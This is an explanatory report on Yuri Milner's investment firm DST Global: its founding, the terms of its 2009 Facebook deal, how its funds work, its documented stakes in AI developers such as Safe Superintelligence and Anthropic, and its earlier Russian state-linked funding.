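# DST Global and its investments in frontier AI developers

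## How DST Global began and how it invests

DST Global is a late-stage investor, meaning that it buys shares in private technology companies, usually when they are already large or highly valued and often shortly before they go public. Yuri Milner, a Moscow-born physicist who had worked in banking and then in the internet industry, founded it in 2009 as an offshoot of Digital Sky Technologies, a Russian internet group. DST Global became known for its stake in Facebook and spent the next decade investing in consumer internet companies around the world. Since 2024 it has also invested in frontier AI developers, the companies (or "laboratories") that build the most capable general AI models or were founded to do so.

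### Mail.ru and Digital Sky Technologies

Milner studied theoretical physics in Moscow, went to the Wharton business school in Pennsylvania in 1990, and then worked at the World Bank and at Menatep, a Russian bank. *Facebook’s friend in Russia* (Hempel, 2010) traces his move into the internet to a Morgan Stanley report on the European internet that he read in 1999, which persuaded him that Russian versions of eBay and Yahoo were bound to appear. He founded NetBridge to finance them with Gregory Finger, who ran the Moscow office of an American investment fund. The dot-com crash followed almost immediately. NetBridge merged with the owner of Mail.ru, a free email service, and Milner ran the combined business from 2001 to 2003, sacking most of the staff.

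Yuri Milner founded Digital Sky Technologies, later renamed Mail.ru Group, in 2005, though he began investing in the internet in 1999. *Internet Technology*, a page on Milner's website, dates the company's founding to 1999. The best evidence for 2005 is the prospectus for the company's 2010 flotation, since the company accepted legal responsibility for its accuracy. The prospectus, Mail.ru Group's *Offering of 32,925,783 Ordinary Shares* (2010), states that Milner "founded the Company in 2005" and "started investing in the Internet sector in 1999". Facebook (2009) also gave 2005 when it announced Digital Sky's investment, and Mail.Ru Group's *Annual report 2010* dates the group's formation to 2005, with "origins" going back to 1998.

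Digital Sky was a holding company that bought stakes with its own shareholders' money, kept them, and helped run some of the businesses. In 2007 it paid $16.3 million for just under a quarter of VKontakte, which became Russia's largest social network. It took control of the Mail.ru business only in December 2008. The last large stake came in 2010, when the South African media group Naspers swapped its 39.3% of Mail.ru, plus $388 million in cash, for 28.7% of Digital Sky (*DST Gains Full Control of Mail.ru*, The Moscow Times). By the start of 2009, the group already had figures from its own companies on how social networks earn money from games, virtual gifts and small payments in a country where online advertising was weak, and Milner had these to offer Facebook.

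### The Facebook deal of May 2009

In January 2009 Milner telephoned Facebook's chief financial officer, Gideon Yu, who told him not to make the trip just for a meeting. Milner was in a Palo Alto Starbucks at eleven the next morning. In the deal that followed, Digital Sky paid Facebook $200 million for preferred stock amounting to 1.96% of the company, at a $10 billion valuation. It also said it would offer to buy at least $100 million of shares from existing holders.

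In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors, one of whom, the lead investor, usually negotiates the price. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation adds the new money. An investor's stake is its investment divided by the post-money valuation. Here, $200 million divided by 0.0196 is about $10.2 billion, so the announced numbers fit a post-money valuation of $10.2 billion and a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. If $10 billion had been the post-money valuation, $200 million would have bought exactly 2%.

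The first part of the deal was a primary purchase, in which the investor buys new shares and the company receives the money, which an AI laboratory could spend on computers. The second was a secondary purchase, in which the investor buys existing shares from employees or earlier investors, who receive the money instead of the company. Digital Sky made its secondary purchase through a tender offer, an open invitation to a group of shareholders to sell at a stated price. Hempel (2009) reported in *How Facebook employees can cash out* that the price was $14.77 a share, which valued Facebook at $6.5 billion.

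That is 35% below the headline figure. Part of the gap reflects the kind of share. The employees held common stock, which lacks the extra rights of preferred stock, typically a claim to be paid first if the company is sold or fails. Part of the gap also seems to come from bargaining. Vaughn Smith, who worked on the deal for Facebook, told The Generalist, a business newsletter that profiled DST Global in 2021, that the harder Facebook pushed on valuation, the more it had to find other terms that suited the buyer. According to Mail.ru Group, Digital Sky had spent $300.6 million on 3.33% of Facebook by September 2009. The average valuation was therefore about $9 billion, a blend of the $10 billion headline figure and lower prices.

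The valuation was still high for the spring of 2009. eWeek (2009) noted that Microsoft had invested at a valuation of $15 billion in October 2007, but that was before the financial crisis. Smith recalled that when Milner approached, the consensus valuation was somewhere between $1 billion and $4 billion.

People remember the deal, though, for the control Milner gave up. Digital Sky took no board seat and no observer rights, which would have let it attend board meetings without voting. Facebook described this as its practice "with other recent investors", so Milner did not invent the arrangement. According to The Generalist, Milner later said he went further and let Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, vote Digital Sky's shares.

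Such an agreement is called a voting proxy. If an investor with 10% of the votes signs one, the founder gains those votes and any potential opposing coalition loses them. Proxies are one route to founder control, in which founders keep the deciding votes although others own most of the shares. The other common route is a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Milner's own company, Mail.ru Group, had this structure, with 25 votes for each Class A share and one for each ordinary share.

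### Why founders liked it

Hempel found that within 16 months, entrepreneurs were asking investors for "DST-style" deals, meaning a lot of money at a high valuation with no loss of control. She added that Milner also generally didn't take preferred shares, although the Facebook investment had begun with them.

Milner's secondary purchases of employees' shares mattered at least as much as the lack of a board seat. Companies were staying private for longer, and employees who had been millionaires on paper for years could not sell their shares. A founder who wanted to keep them had to go public, sell the company or find someone to buy their shares. Jeremy Stoppelman, co-founder of the review site Yelp, told Hempel that nobody had offered such deals before, and he used the Facebook terms as a model when negotiating $100 million from a different investor.

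Milner's speed also helped. With no investment committee to consult, he proposed terms on the spot to Groupon, a discount-voucher site, and got the deal moving within 24 hours.

This approach also served DST Global's own interests. Milner told Hempel that he was trying "to mimic the public investment pattern", by which he meant holding shares as a stock-market investor does, with no inside role in any one company and so no conflict of interest in owning its competitors. A board seat at one social network would have made it hard to fund three others. Goodwill also had a cash value, by Milner's account. He has said that in 2014, after DST Global had tried and failed for years to invest in the messaging service WhatsApp, he advised its chief executive to accept a $19 billion offer from Facebook. The two companies' heads, he said, then let DST Global buy in at about a third of that price.

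DST gave up its votes but could still advise Facebook, though Zuckerberg was free to ignore the advice. He met Milner about once a month and drew on the Russian networks' experience when Facebook designed its virtual currency, Facebook Credits.

### The split from Mail.ru

Digital Sky had funded its Facebook investment from its own balance sheet, and Milner later recalled that all of its owners except the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov had advised against it. A holding company of Russian websites was a poor base for more deals of that size, because each one would compete with the Russian businesses for cash. The group was also preparing to go public, and investors would want to know what sort of company they were buying. Milner therefore started DST Global in 2009 as a separate manager that could raise outside money for foreign investments.

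The old company took the Russian part of the business. In September 2010 it renamed itself Mail.ru Group to "better reflect the operational nature of the business", according to a statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *DST Changes Its Name* (2010). In November it floated in London at $27.70 a share, which valued it at about $5.4 billion. It kept small stakes in Facebook (2.38%), Groupon (5.13%) and the games company Zynga (1.47%), but told investors it did not expect to make many more such investments. DST Global held larger stakes in Facebook and Zynga.

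The two firms stayed close for a while after they formally separated. Milner chaired Mail.ru Group and was chief executive of DST Global, the firms shared two directors, and Usmanov had an interest in both. Mail.ru Group agreed to give DST Global free office space. In return it got a tag-along right, meaning that if DST Global sold certain Facebook or Zynga shares, Mail.ru Group could sell some of its own to the same buyer on the same terms. The agreement did not stop DST Global from taking deals that Mail.ru Group might have wanted. Milner gave up the chairmanship in March 2012, and the firms have been independent since.

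### How the funds work

DST Global invests through funds, which, unlike a holding company, use outside investors' money for a limited time. These investors, called limited partners, promise money at the start, do not choose the investments, and expect their money back with a profit, usually within about ten years. Typical limited partners are pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds (which invest on behalf of states) and rich families. In its first years, Milner's group relied instead on a few large backers, including Goldman Sachs, the American fund Tiger Global and Usmanov. Russian state-owned investors also put money into some of the early funds. Primack (2010), in *DST plans to raise giant venture capital fund*, reported a plan to raise about $1 billion from traditional limited partners.

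The manager charges a yearly management fee, customarily about 2% of the money committed, and keeps a share of the profit, customarily 20%, called carried interest. These are the industry's usual rates, not DST Global's own. If a fund invests $1 billion and eventually sells its shares for $3 billion, the manager keeps $400 million of the $2 billion profit, on top of the fees. That $400 million depends on choosing companies whose shares rise in price and being able to invest in them, not on how the manager votes its shares or whether it votes at all.

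It also depends on getting out. An investor in a private company makes its profit at the exit, when it sells. The company may float on a stock exchange (an initial public offering, or IPO), another company may buy it, or the fund may find a private buyer for its shares. Facebook's flotation in May 2012 is a well-documented example. The Moscow Times' *Mail.ru, DST Specify Facebook Plans* (2012) listed the shares that Milner's funds meant to sell:

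| Vehicle | Facebook shares for sale |
|---|---|
| DST Global | 3,442,708 |
| DST Global II | 1,199,040 |
| DST Global III | 339,443 |
| DST USA | 5,647,205 |
| DST USA II | 15,627,576 |
| Total | 26,255,972 |

At the expected price of $28 to $35 a share, the sale would bring in $735 million to $919 million. The buyer had paid employees $14.77 a share in 2009, or $2.95 adjusted for Facebook's five-for-one stock split in 2010. The expected price was roughly nine to twelve times that.

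The table also shows why it is hard to say what "DST Global" owns. The firm held its shares in one company through five legal entities, and the two without "Global" in their names held most of the shares on sale. Late-stage investors often set up special-purpose vehicles alongside their main funds, each created to hold shares in a single company. These vehicles may have different investors from the main funds.

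One weakness of the model is that a shareholder without a board seat or votes cannot make a founder go public. Hempel listed this among the risks of Milner's strategy in 2010, when Zuckerberg was in no hurry to go public and Milner could not tell his investors when they would get their money back.

### Size, portfolio and people

DST Global publishes little about itself, and the documented figures are much smaller than the one people usually repeat. *Yuri Milner adds $1.7 billion to his VC war chest* (Primack, 2015) drew on filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The fifth fund had raised $1.7 billion by August 2015, possibly with more to come. The third and fourth funds together held assets worth about $2.87 billion that March, which includes paper gains and so is not the amount they raised. There were also dozens of other investment vehicles.

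The usual figure for DST Global's assets under management is $50 billion. It comes from a 2021 profile in The Generalist, which gives it as a rough number from one unnamed source. Assets under management normally include unsold shares at their latest valuation, and technology companies' valuations were very high in 2021. The estimate may be right, but it is now five years old and no filing confirms it.

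In 2010 Milner planned to make two to four investments a year, but in 2021 the firm made 73, typically investing around $200 million in each. By then the portfolio included Twitter, Airbnb, Spotify, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The firm often chose a type of business and invested in companies of that type in several countries. In food delivery, it backed DoorDash in the United States, Deliveroo in Europe, Rappi in Colombia and Gojek in Indonesia.

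At the time of that profile, Milner ran the firm with four partners, Saurabh Gupta, John Lindfors, Rahul Mehta and Tom Stafford, who had each been there for more than ten years. Alexander Tamas, who had worked on the Facebook deal from the start, had left to found his own firm, Vy Capital. It is less clear how much the partners decide. The Information once described DST Global as "essentially a one-man show", with a small team of former Goldman Sachs bankers who helped raise funds and check companies before a purchase. In 2021, one of The Generalist's sources said of Milner that "to a large extent, he is the firm".

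## Which AI developers DST Global has funded

DST Global does not publish its holdings, so the best evidence for a stake usually comes from the company it invested in. Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral have named DST Global as an investor, but OpenAI and xAI have not. None of the three has disclosed how much DST Global invested, so estimates of its stakes have to start from the size of the whole round.

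### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) lists DST Global on its updates page as one of five investors in the $1 billion it raised in September 2024 (SSI, 2025). The others listed are NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Sequoia and SV Angel. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They set out to build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and to sell nothing else before then.

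This was an unusual deal for a late-stage investor. SSI was three months old and had ten employees, no revenue and no product, but it was priced like a late-stage company. Business Day (2024), carrying a Reuters story, reported that SSI declined to disclose its valuation but that sources close to the matter put it at $5 billion.

The sources did not specify whether the $5 billion valuation was post-money or pre-money. If it was post-money, the five investors together bought 20% of SSI ($1 billion out of $5 billion). If it was pre-money, they bought 16.7% ($1 billion out of $6 billion). Investors rarely split a round equally, but if these five had, each would have paid $200 million, also DST Global's typical cheque in 2021, for 4% or 3.3% of the company. DST Global's actual share could be well above or below that.

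SSI's investors paid entirely in cash, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion*. Cloud companies that invest in AI laboratories often pay partly in credits for their own cloud services, which ties the laboratory to one supplier. SSI planned to spend the money on computing power and staff but had not yet chosen its computing suppliers.

Gross was on both sides of the deal. He was SSI's chief executive and in charge of its fundraising, and he also ran NFDG, one of the five investors, with Nat Friedman. A high share price would let SSI sell a smaller stake for the same money, while a low one would benefit NFDG. The four outside investors had their own reasons to bargain, which would have limited any harm, but neither SSI nor Reuters described who negotiated the price or whether Gross stepped aside.

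Gross told Reuters that SSI wanted investors who would "understand, respect and support our mission", which included a couple of years of research before bringing anything to market. SSI also promised that its business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI was an ordinary for-profit company, unlike OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had been able to dismiss its chief executive. The promise therefore depended on the patience of SSI's shareholders and on how many votes the founders kept. SSI has not disclosed the founders' voting power.

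Axios warned that $1 billion might not last long and that SSI could need cash often. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* reported that SSI was in funding talks in February 2025 at a valuation at least four times that of September. By April, SSI had raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation. Greenoaks, an American investment firm, led the round with $500 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

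DST Global probably bought more shares in that round, though the evidence is weaker than for 2024. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation* named it as a participant, citing several people familiar with the matter. Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence* also named it, citing Reuters. But AIN (2025), which relied on the Financial Times and Reuters, named Greenoaks, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet and Nvidia, not DST Global. SSI never published its own list of investors in the round.

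SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership on 27 July 2026 in a joint release that named Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Greenoaks and Sequoia among SSI's investors (Nvidia, 2026). This is good evidence that DST Global was still a shareholder in 2026. It doesn't show whether DST Global invested again in 2025, because the shares it bought in 2024 would have been enough to put it on the list.

The SSI shares from DST Global's first purchase were worth 5 to 6.5 times as much in April 2025 as in September 2024, assuming SSI issued few other shares in between. The range depends on which valuations included the newly raised money. A $200 million investment would have grown to between $1.0 billion and $1.3 billion. SSI has not gone public or been sold, so DST Global has probably not realized that gain.

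SSI's leadership has changed since DST Global invested. Gross left on 29 June 2025. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president, and the two still lead the company. Sutskever told staff and investors that the rumoured takeover interest was flattering but that SSI would see its work through.

Nvidia was SSI's next large backer, investing as part of the July 2026 partnership. The companies called the investment "substantial" without giving a figure, and eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion. SSI expected the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI still had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon. Dina gave its valuation as $32 billion, the same as in April 2025, so the price Nvidia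 paid per share remains unclear.

The total SSI has raised is also unclear. PitchBook, a financial data company, counted $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave $7 billion as the total and said about $5 billion would come from Nvidia. That would leave $2 billion from everyone else, less than the $3 billion SSI raised in its first two known rounds. If PitchBook's count is right, $4 billion came from sources that SSI has not announced. DST Global may then have had further chances to invest, but no one has reported that it took them.

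Globes also reported that some investors, including Yuri Milner, were "estimated" to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. It gave no source, so this is weak evidence about Milner. The same article, from late August 2026, relayed an investor's claim that SSI would launch its first model within days, but no launch appears to have followed.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already a large company when DST Global appeared among its investors. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, with revenue running at more than $47 billion a year. This deal was much closer to the kind DST Global usually makes.

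Anthropic's announcement of the round is strong evidence that DST Global invested in May 2026. Anthropic named four firms as leaders, six more as co-leaders, and 18 as "significant investors", including DST Global. It did not define "significant", give amounts for any of the 18, or say whether DST Global already owned Anthropic shares.

The size of the round limits how much DST Global could have invested. Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon. The remaining $50 billion came from the ten leaders and co-leaders, the 18 significant investors, three memory-chip makers (Micron, Samsung and SK hynix), and any investors Anthropic did not name. Split equally among the 31 named investors, that would be about $1.6 billion each. Firms that lead a round generally invest more than those that only join it, so DST Global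 probably invested less than that average.

All the buyers together acquired 6.7% of Anthropic ($65 billion out of $965 billion). A $1 billion cheque would have bought about 0.1%. The same cheque would have gone much further at SSI:

| Round | Post-money valuation | Bought by all investors together | Bought by $200 million | Bought by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, September 2024 | $5 billion | 20% | 4% | 20% |
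| SSI, April 2025 | $32 billion | 6.3% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | 6.7% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

In the SSI rows, the reported valuations are assumed to include the new money. Buying 4% of Anthropic in May 2026 would have cost $38.6 billion, more than three quarters of the $50 billion that DST Global was estimated to manage in 2021. DST Global almost certainly bought only a very small share of Anthropic in this round, even if the investment was among its largest.

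### OpenAI

DST Global does not appear among OpenAI's reported investors, though people who follow AI investment sometimes assume it owns a stake because it has invested in so many other famous technology companies. Axios may have encouraged this assumption when it wrote in 2024 that many of SSI's investors also had stakes in OpenAI. That is true of Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which appear repeatedly among OpenAI's reported investors.

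Microsoft was OpenAI's main source of new money in 2023. The large deals since then have brought in dozens of other investors:

| Date | Amount and kind of deal | Valuation | Some of the investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion, new shares | $157 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, new shares, paid in stages | $300 billion | SoftBank |
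| August 2025 | A further part of the $40 billion | $300 billion | Dragoneer, Blackstone, TPG, T. Rowe Price |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion, existing shares | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price |
| March 2026 | $122 billion, new shares | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft |

Most of the names of OpenAI's 2025 investors come from press reports, which are incomplete. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that Magnetar Capital and Founders Fund were in talks to join SoftBank. For the August instalment, Fortune (2025) listed about a dozen firms, including Tiger Global, Milner's old backer, but not DST Global. Investors had offered about five times as much money as OpenAI wanted, and some existing shareholders got less than they had asked for, so a firm could have wanted to invest that summer and been unable to.

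The October 2025 deal was a secondary purchase from current and former staff. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* named five buyers, again not including DST Global, and reported that holders sold only about two thirds of the $10.3 billion of shares OpenAI had cleared for sale. DST Global has bought employees' shares since its first Facebook deal, so one might expect it to take part in this kind of transaction.

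The fullest list of investors comes from OpenAI (2026), which named 28 in its announcement of the March 2026 round. DST Global was not one of them. OpenAI introduced the longest part of the list with the word "including", so it may have left out some participants. It also raised more than $3 billion through banks from individuals it did not name. The list covers investors who bought new shares from the company, so it would not include anyone who had bought existing shares from an employee or held an interest through another firm's fund.

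Still, the omission is some evidence that DST Global did not invest heavily. OpenAI named much less well-known firms, such as Goanna Capital and Winslow Capital, and would have had little reason to hide a large investment from a famous investor. Amazon put in $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, some of it conditional, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left $12 billion, or 1.4% of OpenAI, for everyone else, including the individuals, so any unnamed participant must have bought a fraction of 1%.

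No reliable source documents a DST Global stake in OpenAI. The firm could own a small, unreported stake, but there is no good reason to list OpenAI in its portfolio.

### xAI and Vy Capital

DST Global is linked to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through Vy Capital, the firm of former DST partner Alexander Tamas. xAI named Vy Capital among the investors in two $6 billion rounds, announced in May and December 2024.

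Vy Capital had invested in Musk's companies before xAI existed. In May 2022, Musk filed a list of investors who had promised to help pay for his purchase of Twitter. Vy Capital had committed $700 million of the $7.1 billion total. DST Global was not on the list. It had invested in Twitter years earlier, but Twitter had since gone public, and Musk's takeover paid ordinary shareholders in cash. DST Global's old investment therefore gave it no stake in the company that Musk renamed X, unless it still had shares and arranged to keep them.

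In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, with its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, so investors in X received about 29% of the combined company. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, also with shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. If Vy kept everything it had bought, its investments in Twitter and xAI are now SpaceX shares, and it cannot sell its stake in the AI business separately from the rocket and satellite businesses.

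None of this makes DST Global an investor in xAI. Vy is a separate firm with its own funds, and DST Global has no claim on Vy's investments just because a former partner started it. For xAI's last large round before the SpaceX deal, which raised $20 billion in January 2026, xAI (2026) named eight investors "amongst other key partners", but neither DST Global nor Vy. As with OpenAI, DST Global could have taken part without being named, but no document shows that it did.

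### Mistral, Reflection AI and Project Prometheus

There is strong evidence that DST Global has funded Mistral, which named it among the existing investors taking part in a €1.7 billion round announced in September 2025. DST Global has probably also funded Reflection AI, an American developer of openly available models, but this is less certain. The evidence is press reports that "DST" joined the company's $2 billion round in October 2025 and an entry in an online database, NeuronFeed's *DST Global*. A stake in Project Prometheus, the AI company that Jeff Bezos helps run, is unconfirmed, and NeuronFeed does not include it among DST Global's four AI rounds. NeuronFeed lists $82.1 billion of "deal flow" for DST Global across those rounds, but most of that must be other investors' money, because Anthropic's round alone accounts for $65 billion.

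## Who financed DST Global, and what Yuri Milner believes

Some of DST Global's early money came from the Russian state. VTB, a state-owned bank, paid for a large part of the firm's Twitter stake in 2011. A subsidiary of Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, lent money to a company that invested in DST Global's Facebook stake. The firm sold both stakes years before it funded any AI laboratory, and Milner says it has raised no Russian money since 2011. The names of most of its current investors are unknown.

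### The money behind Twitter and Facebook

In the autumn of 2010, someone at a technology conference in San Francisco asked Milner on stage who his investors were. He repeatedly turned to the moderator with a look of incomprehension and did not answer, according to the Benton Institute's *Kremlin Cash Behind Billionaire’s Twitter and Facebook Investments*, a summary of a New York Times article.

In November 2017, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), working with the New York Times, the BBC and other news organizations, published a fuller account of DST Global's financing. The reporters used the Paradise Papers, a leak of confidential records about offshore companies, along with the earlier Panama Papers leak and the Isle of Man's public company register.

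The Twitter money is easier to trace. According to ICIJ's *Kremlin-owned Firms Linked to Major Investments in Twitter and Facebook*, VTB paid at least $191 million in July 2011 for the vast majority of the shares in DST Investments 3, an Isle of Man company. That same month, almost half of the money for DST Global's Twitter stake came through this company. VTB and Milner both confirmed the bank's investment.

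Several months after Twitter went public in late 2013, VTB transferred most of its shares in DST Investments 3 to Kanton Services, a British Virgin Islands company with several links to Alisher Usmanov. Kanton already owned some shares but seems to have put little money into the deal. VTB said it had sold its stake at a profit. DST Global would not discuss any arrangement between VTB and Kanton, so it is unclear what Kanton paid or why it wanted the shares.

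Kanton also connects Gazprom to Facebook. Gazprom Investholding, a Gazprom subsidiary, lent Kanton hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Panama Papers records described in bne IntelliNews' *What the “Paradise Papers” missed*. Kanton invested in one of the DST vehicles that bought Facebook shares. That vehicle held about $1 billion in Facebook shares shortly before the company's 2012 initial public offering, according to ICIJ's *Senators Urge Adding Usmanov To Official Oligarch List, Citing Paradise Papers Revelations*. Usmanov ran Gazprom Investholding while investing in Facebook alongside Milner, and one of his business associates owned all of Kanton's shares as recently as 2009.

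The evidence is weakest on whether the loans paid for the Facebook shares. Gazprom Investholding confirmed the loans but said they were for "general corporate purposes". Milner confirmed that Kanton had invested, but said he first heard of a possible Gazprom connection when the reporters contacted him in September 2017. He also argued that Kanton could have paid with other money. It could have, but the loans could still have helped fund the purchase indirectly, because a loan that covers a company's other costs frees its own cash to buy shares.

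David Zweighaft, a forensic accountant who reviewed key documents for ICIJ, concluded that "Kanton was being backed by Gazprom". The accounting firm KPMG reported in 2018 that Gazprom had not financed Usmanov's investment in the DST funds that bought Facebook shares, but Gazprom had commissioned the report. Gazprom's part in the Facebook deal is therefore plausible but unproven, unlike VTB's part in the Twitter deal, which is certain.

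### The case against Milner and his reply

Critics object above all to the secrecy. For six years, the public did not know that a Russian state bank had a financial interest in Twitter. Anyone could consult the Isle of Man register, but they had to know which company to look up. Critics also point to the investors' ties to the Kremlin. Sergey Aleksashenko, an economist who had served on VTB's board in the 1990s, told ICIJ, "Whatever the Kremlin wants, VTB is ready to do." Ilya Zaslavskiy, an adviser to a think-tank project on kleptocracy, said the Kremlin used Gazprom Investholding for "politically important and strategically important deals".

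From May 2009, the month of the first Facebook deal, until January 2012, Milner himself sat on a modernization commission set up by Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president. While he held this government advisory role, he was investing a state bank's money in an American social network, and his main Russian partner was running a state company's investment arm. Milner told the reporters that his father had warned him to stay out of politics and that he still followed this advice, which is hard to reconcile with serving on a presidential commission, even one concerned with the economy.

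But the critics have not shown that Russia gained anything except a profit. ICIJ found no indication that the Kremlin had acquired influence over Facebook or Twitter, or inside information about them. The terms of the investments also make little sense as an attempt to take control of a social network. DST Global had no board seats and left its votes to the founders, and VTB was a passive investor with no control over the DST vehicle.

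An intelligence service might value the access Milner had through his monthly talks with Zuckerberg more than a few per cent of the votes. There is no evidence that Milner passed anything on.

The journalist Seth Hettena suggests a more ordinary motive for Usmanov. Usmanov had bought a large stake in Arsenal, the London football club, and a stake in Facebook may have offered him the same kind of respectability in America. Usmanov recalled that he hadn't heard of Facebook when Milner phoned to ask him about it in 2009, though his nephews had.

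Milner also pointed out that relations between the United States and Russia were better at the time. The Obama administration was pursuing a "reset" with Russia, VTB's shares traded in London, and the United States did not sanction the bank until 2014. He said it had "never even occurred" to him then that VTB was anything but an ordinary investor.

Milner's remaining defence is that the Russian money was a small part of the total. In 2017 he said Russian government institutions had supplied less than 5% of DST Global's capital. *DST Global, Yuri Milner and Russia*, a fact sheet on his website, puts VTB's share at less than 3% and says the firm had returned all of it by 2014.

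The lower figure is probably right. VTB's $191 million would be 2.7% of $7 billion, and DST Global has almost certainly raised more than $7 billion, since its second, fifth and ninth funds alone raised about $6.6 billion. VTB contributed more than $191 million, because it also helped to finance DST Global's investment in JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. If DST Global had raised exactly $7 billion, VTB could have contributed only another $19 million before reaching the 3% limit, but a larger total would allow more.

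But these percentages understate how much VTB mattered in 2011, because they compare its money with everything DST Global has ever raised, including billions raised a decade later. In 2011, VTB's $191 million equaled about a fifth of DST Global's new $900 million fund, and it probably paid for more than a third of the Twitter stake. The fact sheet says VTB invested in that deal "alongside more than 40 other investors", which is also a little misleading because VTB held the vast majority of the shares in DST Investments 3.

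The fact sheet dates all of VTB's capital to before 2011. This appears to be a mistake, because it also dates the Twitter investment to 2011, and the records that ICIJ found show VTB investing that July.

Four Republican senators cited the reporting when they asked the Trump administration to consider putting Usmanov on an official list of Russian oligarchs. The list, which the Treasury published in January 2018, also included Milner. His inclusion is poor evidence against him, because the Treasury later did not dispute that it had copied the names from Forbes magazine's list of billionaires.

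### Scrutiny after the invasion of Ukraine

DST Global's history of Russian funding became a business problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments imposed sanctions on Usmanov and tightened those on VTB. "I cannot change the fact we had some Russian funds," Milner said in a March interview carried by the South China Morning Post. DST Global condemned "Russia's war against Ukraine". Milner said he stood behind the statement but declined to give his opinion of Vladimir Putin.

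Ayako Yasuda, a finance professor at the University of California, Davis, thought start-ups had "real reasons to worry" about taking DST Global's money. Founders who had taken it disagreed. Ryan Petersen, who ran the freight company Flexport and had accepted another DST investment that February, said he had "zero concerns". Marc Andreessen, whose firm later invested alongside DST Global in SSI, called Milner a valued friend. Both men had business ties to Milner, so their support was not independent, but they had reputations to lose if he was lying.

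Milner produced a letter from his chief financial officer, Kenneth Leung, describing how the firm checks its investors' identities and guards against money laundering. "If he lies," Milner said of Leung, "he will go to prison." Milner added that some investors had left in recent years because of fees, not politics. In 2018 he had raised DST Global's share of profits to 25%, from the customary 20%.

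At the time of the interview, Milner was still a citizen of both Russia and Israel. That October, he announced that he and his family had finished giving up their Russian citizenship over the summer (Gordon, 2022, *A Russian tech billionaire says he gave up his citizenship months after*). Milner wrote that they had left Russia "for good" in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. According to his fact sheet, he has not been back since and has never met Putin.

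### What this means for the AI stakes

DST Global's past Russian funding is little reason to think that the Russian state has an interest in SSI or Anthropic. By Milner's account, VTB had its capital back ten years before DST Global invested in SSI, and Usmanov last put money into a DST fund in 2011. The fact sheet lists seven later funds, raised between 2012 and 2021, none with Russian capital. Sanctions also generally make it illegal for an American laboratory to knowingly take money from VTB or Usmanov today.

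Milner's assurances do not cover everything. The list of funds ends in 2021, but DST Global invested in SSI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026. In March 2022 Milner expected to need a new fund within a year or two, so some of the money for AI may have come from a fund that is not on the list. VTB had also invested through a separate vehicle set up alongside the main fund. The fact sheet rules out Russian capital in DST Global's "funds" since 2011, but does not make clear whether "funds" includes such vehicles.

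Yuri Milner's website gives only the number of current limited partners (more than 150) and their regions (North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia). Public pension funds and universities sometimes disclose their fund investments, so a few names may be on record elsewhere. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell whether any government has an indirect interest in an AI laboratory through DST Global.

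Any such interest in Anthropic would be tiny. If DST Global had invested $1 billion in the May 2026 round and one limited partner had supplied a fifth of that money, the partner would have an indirect interest of about 0.02%. An indirect interest in SSI could be much larger, because the same sum bought far more of that company.

Milner's own investments can also go unnoticed for years. The South China Morning Post article revealed that he had put about $10 million into SpaceX in 2013 and sold his position two years later for $23.56 million. Because he sold, that investment gives him no stake in xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026.

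### The *Eureka Manifesto*

Milner has been much more open about his beliefs than about his investors. In his short 2021 book, *Eureka Manifesto*, he argues that humanity needs a shared mission, and that it should be to "Explore and Understand our Universe".

Milner begins by observing that successful organizations know what they are trying to achieve. Doctors Without Borders provides medical care, Google organizes information, and the New York Bakery Co. makes bagels. Civilization as a whole has no such aim, and he thinks this helps explain why people quarrel over short-term needs and neglect long-term risks.

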